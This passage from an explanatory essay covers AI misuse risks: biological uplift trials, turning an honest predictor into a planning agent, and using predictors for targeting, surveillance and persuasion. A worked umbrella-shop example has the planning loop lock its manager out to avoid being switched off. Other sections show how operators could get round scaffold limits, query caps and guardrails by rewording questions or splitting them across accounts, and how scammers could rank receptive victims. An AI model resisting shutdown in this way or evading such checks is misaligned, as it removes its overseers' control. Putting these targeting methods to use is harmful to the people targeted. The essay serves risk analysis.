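Part of the explanation is that an expert wrote the exam questions, using the right vocabulary and including the details that matter. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice and describe the problem without that help. Many of the test's questions come with a photograph, but 40% of the AI group in Cambridge never uploaded an image.

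Novices also have trouble recognising bad answers. A beginner could spend a week on a wrong suggestion that a virologist might discard in a minute. In the study of computer tasks, novices with AI who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time. Language models working alone often outscored novices using them, for example by 49% to 25% on a molecular biology test. Practice didn't obviously fix this, since people in Cambridge who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that exams may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, and that their own trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve.

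A novice could learn from a predictor that a suggestion was doubtful, but it would not write out the next steps as a chatbot would. Novices who struggled to get good answers from a chatbot might struggle more with a system that requires precise questions.

Each method also has limits. Knowledge tests involve no users or laboratory work. Scores for written protocols depend on how well graders find errors, and automatic grading can be less reliable. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, because its scoring may accept designs that would not work in a living cell and reject some that would.

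Laboratory trials are more realistic, but the organisers still supplied the equipment and materials and set separate, simplified tasks. A real weapon builder would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention and make all the steps work together. But he could also take longer than eight weeks, get help from other people and use a newer model. None of the laboratory trials described here tested trained biologists.

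### Biological models that only predict or design

Specialised biological models resemble a non-agentic predictor more closely than chatbots do, because they take a sequence or structure and return a prediction or a new design. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, is similar. In 2022 it generated molecules predicted to be toxic, but nobody made them to test the predictions.

In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a model called Evo to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Evo has no goal of its own and learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. The team built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses that could replicate, a success rate of roughly 5%.

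The result provides less evidence about uplift, because experts chose the target, adapted the model, filtered its output and did the laboratory work, and no second team attempted the same task without the model. Phage genomes are also very short and unusually well understood, so the success rate may not hold for other viruses.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to work out which biological AI tools deserve the most concern. Zakaria (2026) presents their index in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* and warns that someone could use such tools to develop new pathogens or to get around existing vaccines and treatments. Fattahi (2026) writes in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the report of that name found misuse potential in 23% of high-performing biological AI tools. This figure doesn't measure how much any of them would raise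 an attacker's chance of success. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows up the index and singles out tools that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate. Many other tools are of little concern, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) sets aside those used for harmless classification or quality control.

General-purpose models are now taking over some of the specialised models' work. Anthropic and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested how well Mythos Preview could predict what a biological sequence will do and then design a better one. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 leading people in the field, and Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match the best of them at both tasks. This is the glue maker's method from the previous section, with a general model doing the scoring as well as the search.

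Agents can also operate specialised tools for someone who lacks the training. SecureBio had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out a protein-design workflow with such tools. It outperformed every other model tested on each step it attempted, but it refused to do the highest-level planning. In another test, it rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions averaged 82% of the originals' performance. Someone who can't obtain a specialised predictor may soon be able to have an agent build one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that connecting a model to tools in this way can also make it provide help that it would otherwise refuse to give.

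It would take a controlled trial with skilled users to measure the uplift from any of these models.

### The dispute over how large the uplift is now

Frosst, Hooker and their co-authors (2024) reviewed the evidence on language models and biological tools and judged that neither posed an immediate risk. They found the studies immature, often speculative and sometimes unclear about their methods. Frosst and Hooker worked at the AI company Cohere.

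Sceptics have a stronger case today than they did then. The one large randomised trial in a laboratory found no difference in how many people finished with and without AI. Participants had a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, and the AI group had unfiltered models, but only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the actual figure. Biologists with PhDs who used a 2026 model still wrote protocols containing at least two fatal errors. Much of the evidence for large uplift comes from written answers, and some of it comes from companies evaluating their own products.

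This case is convincing when applied to an untrained person working alone with the models of mid-2025, but weaker for everyone else. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because experts will gain dangerous abilities first and matter more for the worst outcomes. The trial with Mythos Preview offers some support for this, since trained people using the newer model made fewer fatal errors. Harvard's Belfer Center still regards lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk.

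AI companies act as though the uplift might be large. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with a basic technical background, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* put its models in the "High" category for biological and chemical capability. Both classifications are precautions, and Anthropic calls its own conservative and says it is hard to be sure whether a model passes the threshold. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination*, urges the company to run larger studies with people and to have independent experts assess the risk.

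Even a reliable figure for uplift would not directly predict the number of attacks, because most people who become more capable have no wish to cause an outbreak. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

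The broadest assessment is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led and more than 30 countries back. According to Inside Privacy, the report finds that AI systems can already write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, but that overall the real-world risk remains substantially uncertain. It appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the Cambridge results and about two months before Mythos Preview. The Cambridge trial has since reduced the uncertainty about novices, at least for 2025 models, but the risk from skilled groups with their own laboratories is still very uncertain.

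## How an operator can turn an honest predictor into the planner of an agent

In the trials described so far, people read a model's answers and decided what to do next. An operator, who controls the code around a predictor, can leave that decision to a program. The program queries the predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve a goal, carries out the most promising action, records the result and queries the predictor again. Together, the predictor and the program form an agent, even though the predictor still returns only honest probabilities.

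Bengio and colleagues warned about this conversion in 2025, and it can happen by accident. A laboratory that first automated the questions it asks the predictor, and later its experiments, might end up with an agent without deciding to build one. Companies also have commercial reasons to build one on purpose.

### The planning loop

The loop has five steps:

1. List the actions that are possible now.
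2. For each action, ask the predictor for the probability of reaching the goal, given that action and everything that has happened so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the result and add it to the history.
5. Go back to the first step, until the goal is reached or time runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to a single rule:

choose the a that maximizes Q(goal | do(a), history)

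Q is the predictor's probability, and the history is a written record of past actions and results. The notation do(a) means that someone deliberately takes action a. As with the fan for the engineer's pump, the predictor estimates the effect of taking the action rather than what accompanied it in past records.

Say a shop has 100 umbrellas and wants to sell all of them within two weeks for at least £900 in total. Each week it can charge £8, £10 or £12. The program queries the predictor for the chance of meeting this goal at each price, and the shop charges £10 in the first week because that gives the best chance. It sells 70 umbrellas. The program adds this result to the history and queries the predictor again for the second week.

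| Price | Chance of reaching the goal, before week one | Chance after selling 70 umbrellas at £10 |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| £10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| £12 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The shop now has £700 in the till and 30 umbrellas left. It needs only another £200 to reach £900, so £8 is now the best price instead of the worst. That price was risky in the first week because if the shop had sold more than 75 umbrellas at £8, it could not have reached £900 even by charging £12 for the rest.

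The first-week estimates depend on what the shop will charge in the second week. The program can leave the predictor to allow for that, or it can do the calculation itself:

chance for a = Σ P(result | do(a), history) × (best chance available after that result)

The sum runs over the possible results. Suppose that at £10 the shop is equally likely to sell 70 umbrellas or 40. If it sells 70, its best chance is 0.9. If it sells 40, it needs £500 from the remaining 60 umbrellas, and its best chance is 0.2. The average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, as in the table.

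### Which part supplies what

Zhu and Cai's review of research on AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), divides an agent into four parts: the model, the software around it (often called a harness), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. An ability that seems to belong to the model may come from another part.

In the shop, the operator supplies the goal. The loop supplies memory and persistence by storing the sales figures and querying the predictor until the two weeks are up. The link to the tills supplies the affordances, and the predictor supplies the foresight. Without the line that picks the highest number, the predictor still returns the same three probabilities, but no price changes. If someone rewrites the goal as driving the shop across the road out of business, the predictor works just as well for that goal.

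The operator already has the predictor, which is the hard part to build, and most of the other parts are easy to get. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) print the entire control loop of their robot system in about twenty lines of code. Zhu and Cai describe open standards that connect models to software tools. They also describe a common driver layer, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, that could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable devices.

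Bengio and colleagues say that one advantage of their 2026 design is that any goals are in code that auditors can read, but a hostile operator writes that code and does not have to show it to anyone.

### Why the plans may include seeking money and control

So far the program could only choose among three prices. Suppose the shop lets it consider any action someone can describe in words, and sets the goal of selling 5,000 umbrellas this year. The predictor puts the chance of success at 70% if the program runs all year and 20% if the manager switches it off. There is a one-in-five chance that she will do so. If the program leaves her access in place, its chance of reaching the target is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. If it first cancels her access, its chance is 70%.

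The rule selects the action with the highest probability, so the program locks the manager out. The predictor has correctly estimated that the program is more likely to reach the target if nobody can stop it. Nobody asked for the lockout, and the predictor has no goal of keeping the program running. An accurate predictor would also account for the chance that the manager notices and calls an engineer, so the rule would reject clumsy attempts in favor of ones likely to work.

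More generally, borrowing money can help because it opens up new options, and the best choice from a long list is at least as good as the best choice from part of it. An action that adds options without giving up much therefore tends to raise the chance of success, whatever the goal. Researchers use the term "instrumental goals" for aims that help in this way, and Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, control over one's surroundings and knowledge of them as examples.

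The Scientist AI's proponents acknowledge that the risks of reward maximization could come back if someone asks it for action plans, "even without a formal reward function". Selecting plans with a high probability of success may resemble maximizing a reward. If the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may find loopholes in them.

One of their remedies is to ask about an imagined world in which the predictor's answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This deals with self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. It doesn't help here, because the operator is asking what locking the manager out would do, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the prediction. The operator can ask about the imagined world and then act on the answer in the real one.

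Limiting the program to a short list of actions is a better safeguard, since a program that can only set three prices cannot cancel anyone's access. A short planning horizon also helps, because acquiring money or control usually helps a plan only later. Bengio and colleagues recommend both limits for AI agents in general. In a planning loop, however, both are settings in the operator's code, so the operator can change them.

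The operator has some reason to keep them, because he could be the manager in this example. If he is likely to interrupt a plan before it finishes, the rule may favour actions that stop him from interfering. Deliberate misuse could then lead to a loss of control that even the operator did not want.

### What the July 2026 theorem covers

The theorem in LawZero's safety case does not rule out any of this. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Designers first name a harmful event, and a predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers from behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event (the natural logarithm of its odds) by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer.

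To get their result, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. They then prove that, at every stage of training,

chance of having a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

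The proof is short. In each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R. It is harder to establish whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor has to make many errors that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that, to be dangerous, would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the figure illustrative and say that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

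The theorem does not cover a hostile scaffold, for three reasons. Its probability is about which predictor training is likely to produce, but the operator chooses his scaffold deliberately. Its definition of danger assumes a working guardrail, which he can remove. And a predictor that is dangerous in the theorem's sense has to make many coordinated errors, whereas the planning loop works best with a predictor that matches the posterior exactly, which is what training aims for.

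The safety case also requires that every choice the scaffold makes follow explicit, audited criteria. A custodian could inspect scaffolds to catch hostile ones, but *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no general method of inspection can always succeed once a fixed model works in a loop with a general-purpose computer. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always determine it, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computation.

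This is a worst-case result. An auditor could read the umbrella program in a few minutes and see that it can only change prices. The proof matters more for loops that can write and run their own code, as many current agents do. When the operator is hostile, the more immediate problem is that he has no reason to allow an audit.

### The cost of searching through plans

Planning this way may require too many questions to be practical. Ten options at each of six steps give a million possible sequences. At one second per question, a single copy of the predictor would need about 12 days to rate them all, while a thousand copies would need about 17 minutes. With twelve steps there are a trillion sequences, which would take a thousand copies about 32 years.

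The operator can avoid rating every sequence by choosing one step at a time, as the shop did, or by keeping a handful of promising partial plans and extending only those.

| Method, with ten options at each of six steps | Questions | Time at 100 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every sequence | 1,000,000 | 27 years |
| Keep the five best partial plans at each step | 260 | 3 days |
| Choose one step at a time | 60 | 1 day |

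These shortcuts can miss good plans that start badly, such as spending the first week's takings on advertising. The program would miss fewer of these plans if the predictor made accurate long-range predictions, because the program ranks partial plans by their chance of reaching the final goal.

A bigger difficulty is that most real projects have too many possible actions to list, so someone has to think of the good ones. The operator can get suggestions in at least three ways.

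An operator can ask the predictor what an expert would write. The 2026 paper describes how to recover the output of an ordinary language model from the Predictor by asking for the probability of each possible next word, picking a word, and repeating. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that their design keeps all of a language model's expressive power, though they have not tested it. If they are right, an operator could have the predictor write out plausible plans word by word.

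An operator can also train a separate network to propose plans. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose such a network for suggesting experiments, and an operator could adapt it by rewarding plans that are likely to reach his goal instead of experiments that yield information. They also mention that small changes turn networks of this kind into approximate optimizers.

The simplest way is to take suggestions from an existing language model and use the predictor to choose among them. If one suggestion in a hundred works, 300 suggestions have a 95% chance of including at least one that works (1 − 0.99^300).

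The predictor still has to give a good plan a high score. As with the glue recipes, choosing the highest-scoring plan out of hundreds favours plans that the predictor overrates. A trained network can also miss whole families of good plans if it never encounters a first example of them. These problems lower the quality of the plans, but the operator only needs one that is good enough.

### Whether a predictor would plan well

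Today's agents get much of their skill from training that rewards them for completing tasks. A Scientist AI would have no such training. Its estimates might be poor for actions that nobody has tried, and the errors could build up over a long plan.

LawZero cannot simply leave this ability out, however, because the guardrail relies on it. To decide whether to block an action, the guardrail needs the probability of harm given that action. The planning loop needs the probability of the goal given an action:

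guardrail: block a if Q(harm | do(a), context) is too high

planner: choose the a with the highest Q(goal | do(a), history)

A predictor has to be able to predict the results of actions to be useful as a guardrail. Planning is somewhat more demanding, because a planner has to rank many reasonable options correctly. A guardrail only has to assess actions that someone else proposes, and it can allow for its errors by blocking anything doubtful.

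Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether access to predictions makes agents better. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator that the models could consult before acting. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so it predicted the result of each action perfectly.

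It rarely helped. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for the other two.

| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

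Gains on some single tasks were larger. GPT-5 crossed the frozen lake 89% of the time with the simulator and 77% without it. But when Qian and colleagues made the models simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell on all four tasks. The models also did worse on tasks where they consulted the simulator more often. That may be partly because they consulted it most when they were already confused, but many got stuck replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it, and that a better simulator would not be enough.

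In the planning loop, ordinary code instead queries the predictor about every option and compares the answers, so the loop doesn't rely on a model to choose when to query or to use the result. The agent also had to interpret the next scene returned by the simulator, whereas a predictor would return the chance of reaching the goal. A conventional search program could probably have crossed the frozen lake by testing routes in the same simulator until one worked.

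The experiments are therefore good evidence that perfect foresight does little for an agent that uses it badly, but weaker evidence against a fixed loop, which Qian and colleagues did not test. They used models from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. But a real predictor would be less reliable than an exact copy of the environment, especially for a plan that depends on how other people react.

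A predictor can also help after an action, by judging whether it worked. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this matters for robots. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, a judge recognises success or failure with accuracy α, and the robot may try up to k times. The chance of completing the step is then

pα(1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here r is the chance that the judge reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, and so triggers another attempt. If each attempt succeeds 85% of the time, a ten-step task without checking succeeds only 20% of the time (0.85^10). With a judge that is right 90% of the time and up to five attempts per step, each step succeeds about 98% of the time and the whole task about 82%, even though the robot is no better at a single attempt.

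The formula assumes that attempts are independent and unlimited. These assumptions suit the shop, which can correct a bad price the following week, but they suit a weapon builder less well, because a failed attempt may use up scarce materials or attract attention. Even for harmless tasks, Zhu and Cai find that the evidence that agents can complete long tasks reliably and recover from mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they can now operate more tools. An operator should expect many of the plans his loop carries out to fail.

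### Limits on memory, question types and numbers of questions

The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes it harder for a hidden goal inside the Predictor to persist, but an operator can still plan with it, because his program stores the history and includes it in every question. Questions have a maximum length, so a long project would need a summary of what has happened so far, which an ordinary language model can write.

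Limits on the type or number of questions would not stop the operator either. If the scaffold enforces them, he can change the scaffold, and then only his computing power limits how much he can ask. The same is true of anyone who steals the weights. LawZero could try to leave questions about the effects of actions out of training, but that would spoil the guardrail, and the operator could get around the omission by rewording his questions. For example, if he describes the shop's price as the result of a coin toss, the price has no connection with demand. The ordinary probability of success at that price is then the same as the probability given do(price).

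The remaining limits on an operator lie outside the predictor. For example, if the predictor estimates that a loan would help, a bank can still refuse to grant one.

A user is easier to restrict than an operator, because someone else controls the interface. The Predictor's statelessness does little to stop him, since he can keep the history on his own computer. It also prevents the Predictor from connecting his sixtieth question with his first. The scaffold can connect them if it keeps a log, and in the 2026 design the guardrail may take past questions into account. Bengio and colleagues warn that many answers, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a larger effect. They treat the guardrail's adequacy over a whole series of answers as a separate assumption that someone has to check for each deployment.

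The interface could refuse questions about reaching goals or about the effects of actions. That would make planning more awkward, but a user could still split a plan into factual questions or use the coin-toss wording. It would also remove much of the predictor's scientific value, because it would block questions like the engineer's about whether a fan would stop her pump from shutting down.

A limit of 100 questions a day would prevent an exhaustive search but hardly affect a user who plans one step at a time. Many loops run slowly because each step takes time in the real world. The shop changes its price once a week, so it needs only three questions a week. A limit low enough to stop the shop would make the system useless to a chemist who wants to screen thousands of candidate drugs.

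Users can also split the work across several accounts and ask only a few innocent-looking questions from each. Franco and Gershenson point out that agents can be provably safe individually and still behave unsafely as a group. A custodian who checks each account separately could approve them all without noticing the plan.

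## Predicting people: targeting, surveillance and persuasion

The umbrella program needed only a prediction of how many people would buy at each price. Other plans depend on predicting whether a particular official will object, which voters will stay at home, or what would make someone hand over a password. Misusing a predictor in this way requires some information about people and a way to reach or punish them, but no laboratory or scarce materials.

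### Why a scientific predictor has to model people

A Scientist AI would learn about people even if nobody wanted it to. Its training records mostly state who claimed what, and they are informative only if it considers why each source made the claim. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat a statement's truth and its author's intentions as possible causes of the author writing it.

Suppose the manufacturer of the chemical in the reservoir says that it is harmless. If that is true, there is a 95% chance that the company would say so. If it is false, there is perhaps an 80% chance that the company would still say so, because it has sales to protect. A predictor that starts at 50% should therefore move only to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). Now suppose a university laboratory makes the same claim. It is also 95% likely to call a harmless chemical harmless, but it has nothing to sell and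 would say this of a harmful one only 10% of the time. The probability then rises to about 90%.

Across millions of authors, this kind of training teaches a predictor how people exaggerate, flatter, hide things and change their minds. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect an honest predictor to model other agents' planning and deception, and the 2025 paper argues that a system can model agents without being one. That argument concerns the predictor's own goals and does not limit what a user can learn about someone else. The training records also include details such as author, venue and date, which can link what one person wrote in different places over many years.

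Engineers could not easily remove the ability to predict people's behavior, because the guardrail relies on it too. Estimating how much harm an answer would do requires predicting what people would do with it. LawZero's non-technical overview suggests barring public users from asking how people would behave, but the ability would remain in the weights for any operator to use.

### Four kinds of question about people

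The engineer at the treatment plant has asked the questions so far, but someone else could also ask questions about her. Suppose her town is about to vote on selling its waterworks, she opposes the sale, and the buyer's campaign manager has a predictor.

| What he predicts | Definition | His question | Misuse it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A population | The share of a group that will do or believe something | How many voters will reject the sale? | Planning propaganda or suppressing an opposition |
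| A named person | The chance that one identified person will do something | Will the engineer speak at Thursday's meeting? | Stalking, intimidation, arrests before a protest |
| A hidden fact | The chance that something undisclosed is already true of a person | Did she leak the inspection report? | Surveillance, blackmail, persecution |
| The effect of a message | How much a message would change what someone believes or does | What would make her stop campaigning? | Manipulation, fraud, election interference |

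The first three can be answered from patterns in past data, but the last needs a causal estimate:

effect of m = P(yes | do(m), record) − P(yes | do(no message), record)

Here m is the message, "yes" is a vote for the sale, and the record is whatever the manager knows about the voter. A loyal supporter may be 95% likely to vote yes with or without a leaflet, so sending him one is a waste. A leaflet that moves someone else from 40% to 45% does more for the campaign, although she will probably still vote no. A system could therefore forecast votes very well and still be useless for persuasion, if it can't predict how a message would change them.

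### Centaur and its critics

The model Centaur is one of the most ambitious attempts to predict human behaviour in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The 60,092 participants made more than 10 million choices, for example between two slot machines whose payouts they had to learn. The extra training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

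The team held back some participants' data from training and tested Centaur on it. The geometric mean of the probabilities Centaur gave to people's actual choices was 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. It also improved on Llama in experiments with a new cover story, an added third option, and logical reasoning, which was absent from its training data.

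Centaur makes these predictions from a transcript of the same person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Its training data include little about differences in age, personality and income, over-represent Western, educated and rich people, and cover learning and decisions better than social behaviour. Binz and colleagues hope to fill these gaps, partly with data from psychiatry. That would make the model more useful to doctors and to anyone who wants to profile people.

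Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press the J key. A model that followed that instruction would have stopped predicting people's choices. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so when only the participants' past choices remained. It did better with the original text, so it does use context. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, perhaps including whether people tend to repeat their last choice. Relying on such cues is a serious flaw in a theory of the mind, but it matters less to someone who only wants forecasts, unless conditions change and the cues stop working.

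Predicting each next choice is also easier than producing a realistic sequence of choices. If people usually stay with the same slot machine, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right most of the time, but it will never switch machines when it generates its own choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur generate its own choices. When the better machine became the worse one, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. It also didn't explore more when it had more turns left, as people tend to. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported human-like exploration in their own simulations of that task.

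The weakness may not matter much to a secret police force that watches someone every day, because officers can keep updating the predictor with what she actually did and ask only about her next step. But a propagandist who wants to rehearse a month-long campaign on simulated people needs to predict the whole sequence.

A propagandist also needs to know what effects his messages would have. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. A Scientist AI is supposed to supply causal theories of this kind. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) shows how simulated people might help someone find them. AI agents developed theories of choice using data from fifty experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers checked the theories against ten experiments with real people and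 report that such theories can generalize to humans. The run took about 24 hours of processor time, and a propagandist could run something similar without hiring a pollster or alerting the public. But the theories concern choices between two options in a laboratory, which are much simpler than deciding how to vote.

### Inferring what someone has not disclosed

The campaign manager wants to know who leaked the inspection report. Fifty employees had access to it, so he starts with a 2% probability for each. The anonymous letter that came with the report contains an unusual phrase that the engineer always uses and that only one in twenty of her colleagues would use. Her probability rises to 29%:

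0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.29

If the letter contains a second, equally rare habit of hers, and the two habits are unrelated, the probability that she wrote it rises to 89%. A casual reader would make little of either habit, but a predictor that had learned how thousands of people write could look for dozens of them. Habits that tend to occur together, such as those shared by people trained at the same college, would be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

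Models can also infer a person's opinions from their other opinions. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about a real person so that it can answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys. The twins predicted answers they had not been given 86% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. In another project, with more than 500 answers per person, twins were right 71.7% of the time, while people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

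A twin can score well on such a test while capturing little about the individual. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, always guessing yes will be right 70% of the time but will never identify anyone who would say no. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study of twins across many tasks, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the real people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. Their answers also reflected stereotypes and were too rational.

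These results suggest that today's twins would be poor evidence about the engineer's private views. They also suggest that she would gain little by keeping her data private, since most of a twin's accuracy comes from what the model has learned about other people. A government may also have her messages, travel records and purchases, which could reveal more than a questionnaire.

Simulating a crowd is easier than simulating a person, because individual errors can cancel out. Researchers have a language model answer a survey as many imaginary people of various ages, regions and political views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews the evidence on these "silicon samples". Argyle and colleagues found that the samples could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, but Bisbee and colleagues found that they could misrepresent how opinions vary within the population and its subgroups.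 *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that they may flatten or caricature identity groups. A campaign that relied on them might estimate the overall vote fairly well but overlook the nurses or young homeowners who disagree with the rest of their group.

Practitioners are already using digital twins, though these problems remain unsolved. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* describes an aggressive move to deploy them in social science and policy research, encouraged by bold promises from industry.

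### Finding the most receptive tenth

Weak predictions about individuals can still help someone choose whom to contact. Suppose a scammer has a list of a million people and can contact only 100,000 of them. On average, 1% of people respond to his message, but among the most receptive tenth, 4% do. He would get 1,000 responses by picking names at random and 4,000 by contacting the most receptive tenth.

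The predictor can find that tenth only if people differ in lasting ways. If responding depends mainly on whether someone is tired when the message arrives, last week's ranking will not help. The scammer also needs information about each person that helps predict who will respond, such as past purchases or posts about money trouble. A list of names and addresses may not be enough.

The ranking does not have to be perfect. Of the million people, 10,000 would respond, and 4,000 of those are in the top tenth, so the other 900,000 people respond at a rate of about 0.67%. If half of the 100,000 people the scammer picks belong to the top tenth and half are typical of the rest, he still gets about 2,300 responses.

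A correlation as low as that of the digital twins could be enough to help a scammer. Suppose people's readiness to respond and the predictor's scores both follow bell curves, and the most ready 1% of people respond. If the correlation between scores and readiness is 0.20, the tenth of people with the highest scores respond at a rate of about 2.2%, more than twice the average. Reaching 4% would take a correlation of about 0.4, and even then 96% of that tenth would ignore the message. The twins' figure comes from survey-style answers, so this is not an estimate for real scams. But it shows why a system that predicts individuals poorly can still be useful for sorting a million of them.

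For the campaign manager, a response counts only if his message caused it. If 4% of the 100,000 people he contacts vote for the sale, but 3% would have done so anyway, he has gained 1,000 votes. He should rank voters by how much the message would change their chance of voting for the sale, which is harder to learn than whether they support it. Learning it usually takes an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, receive no message.

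A health service could use the same method to decide whom to remind about a vaccination. With the scammer's original figures, and if nobody would have come without a reminder, 100,000 reminders would bring in 4,000 people instead of 1,000. A bank could delay suspicious transfers by the customers most likely to fall for a scam, using much the same ranked list as the scammer.

### What changes people's minds

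The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that tailoring a message to its reader adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average effect was 9.4 points, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

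In some conversations, the model knew the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. This personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method of personalizing added more than one point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
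| Letting a predictor choose replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Letting a predictor choose replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

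The rows about choosing replies are the most relevant to a Scientist AI. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This is the planning loop from the previous section, applied to persuasion. Choosing replies this way raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could use the same method.

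The small benefit of personalization is good evidence against the idea that a few facts about a person make them easy to persuade. It is weaker evidence about a predictor with years of someone's messages, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also tested what to say to people, not whom to approach. Participants who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points on average, nearly 6 more than participants overall. So knowing whether someone already agrees may help a campaign more in choosing whom to contact than in shaping the conversation. However, part of that gap arises because people who already agree have less room to move, and someone who goes from 10 to 25 on the scale may still vote no.

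The effects may also be smaller outside an experiment. Participants cast no votes in these experiments, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would voluntarily sustain long, demanding political conversations with an AI.

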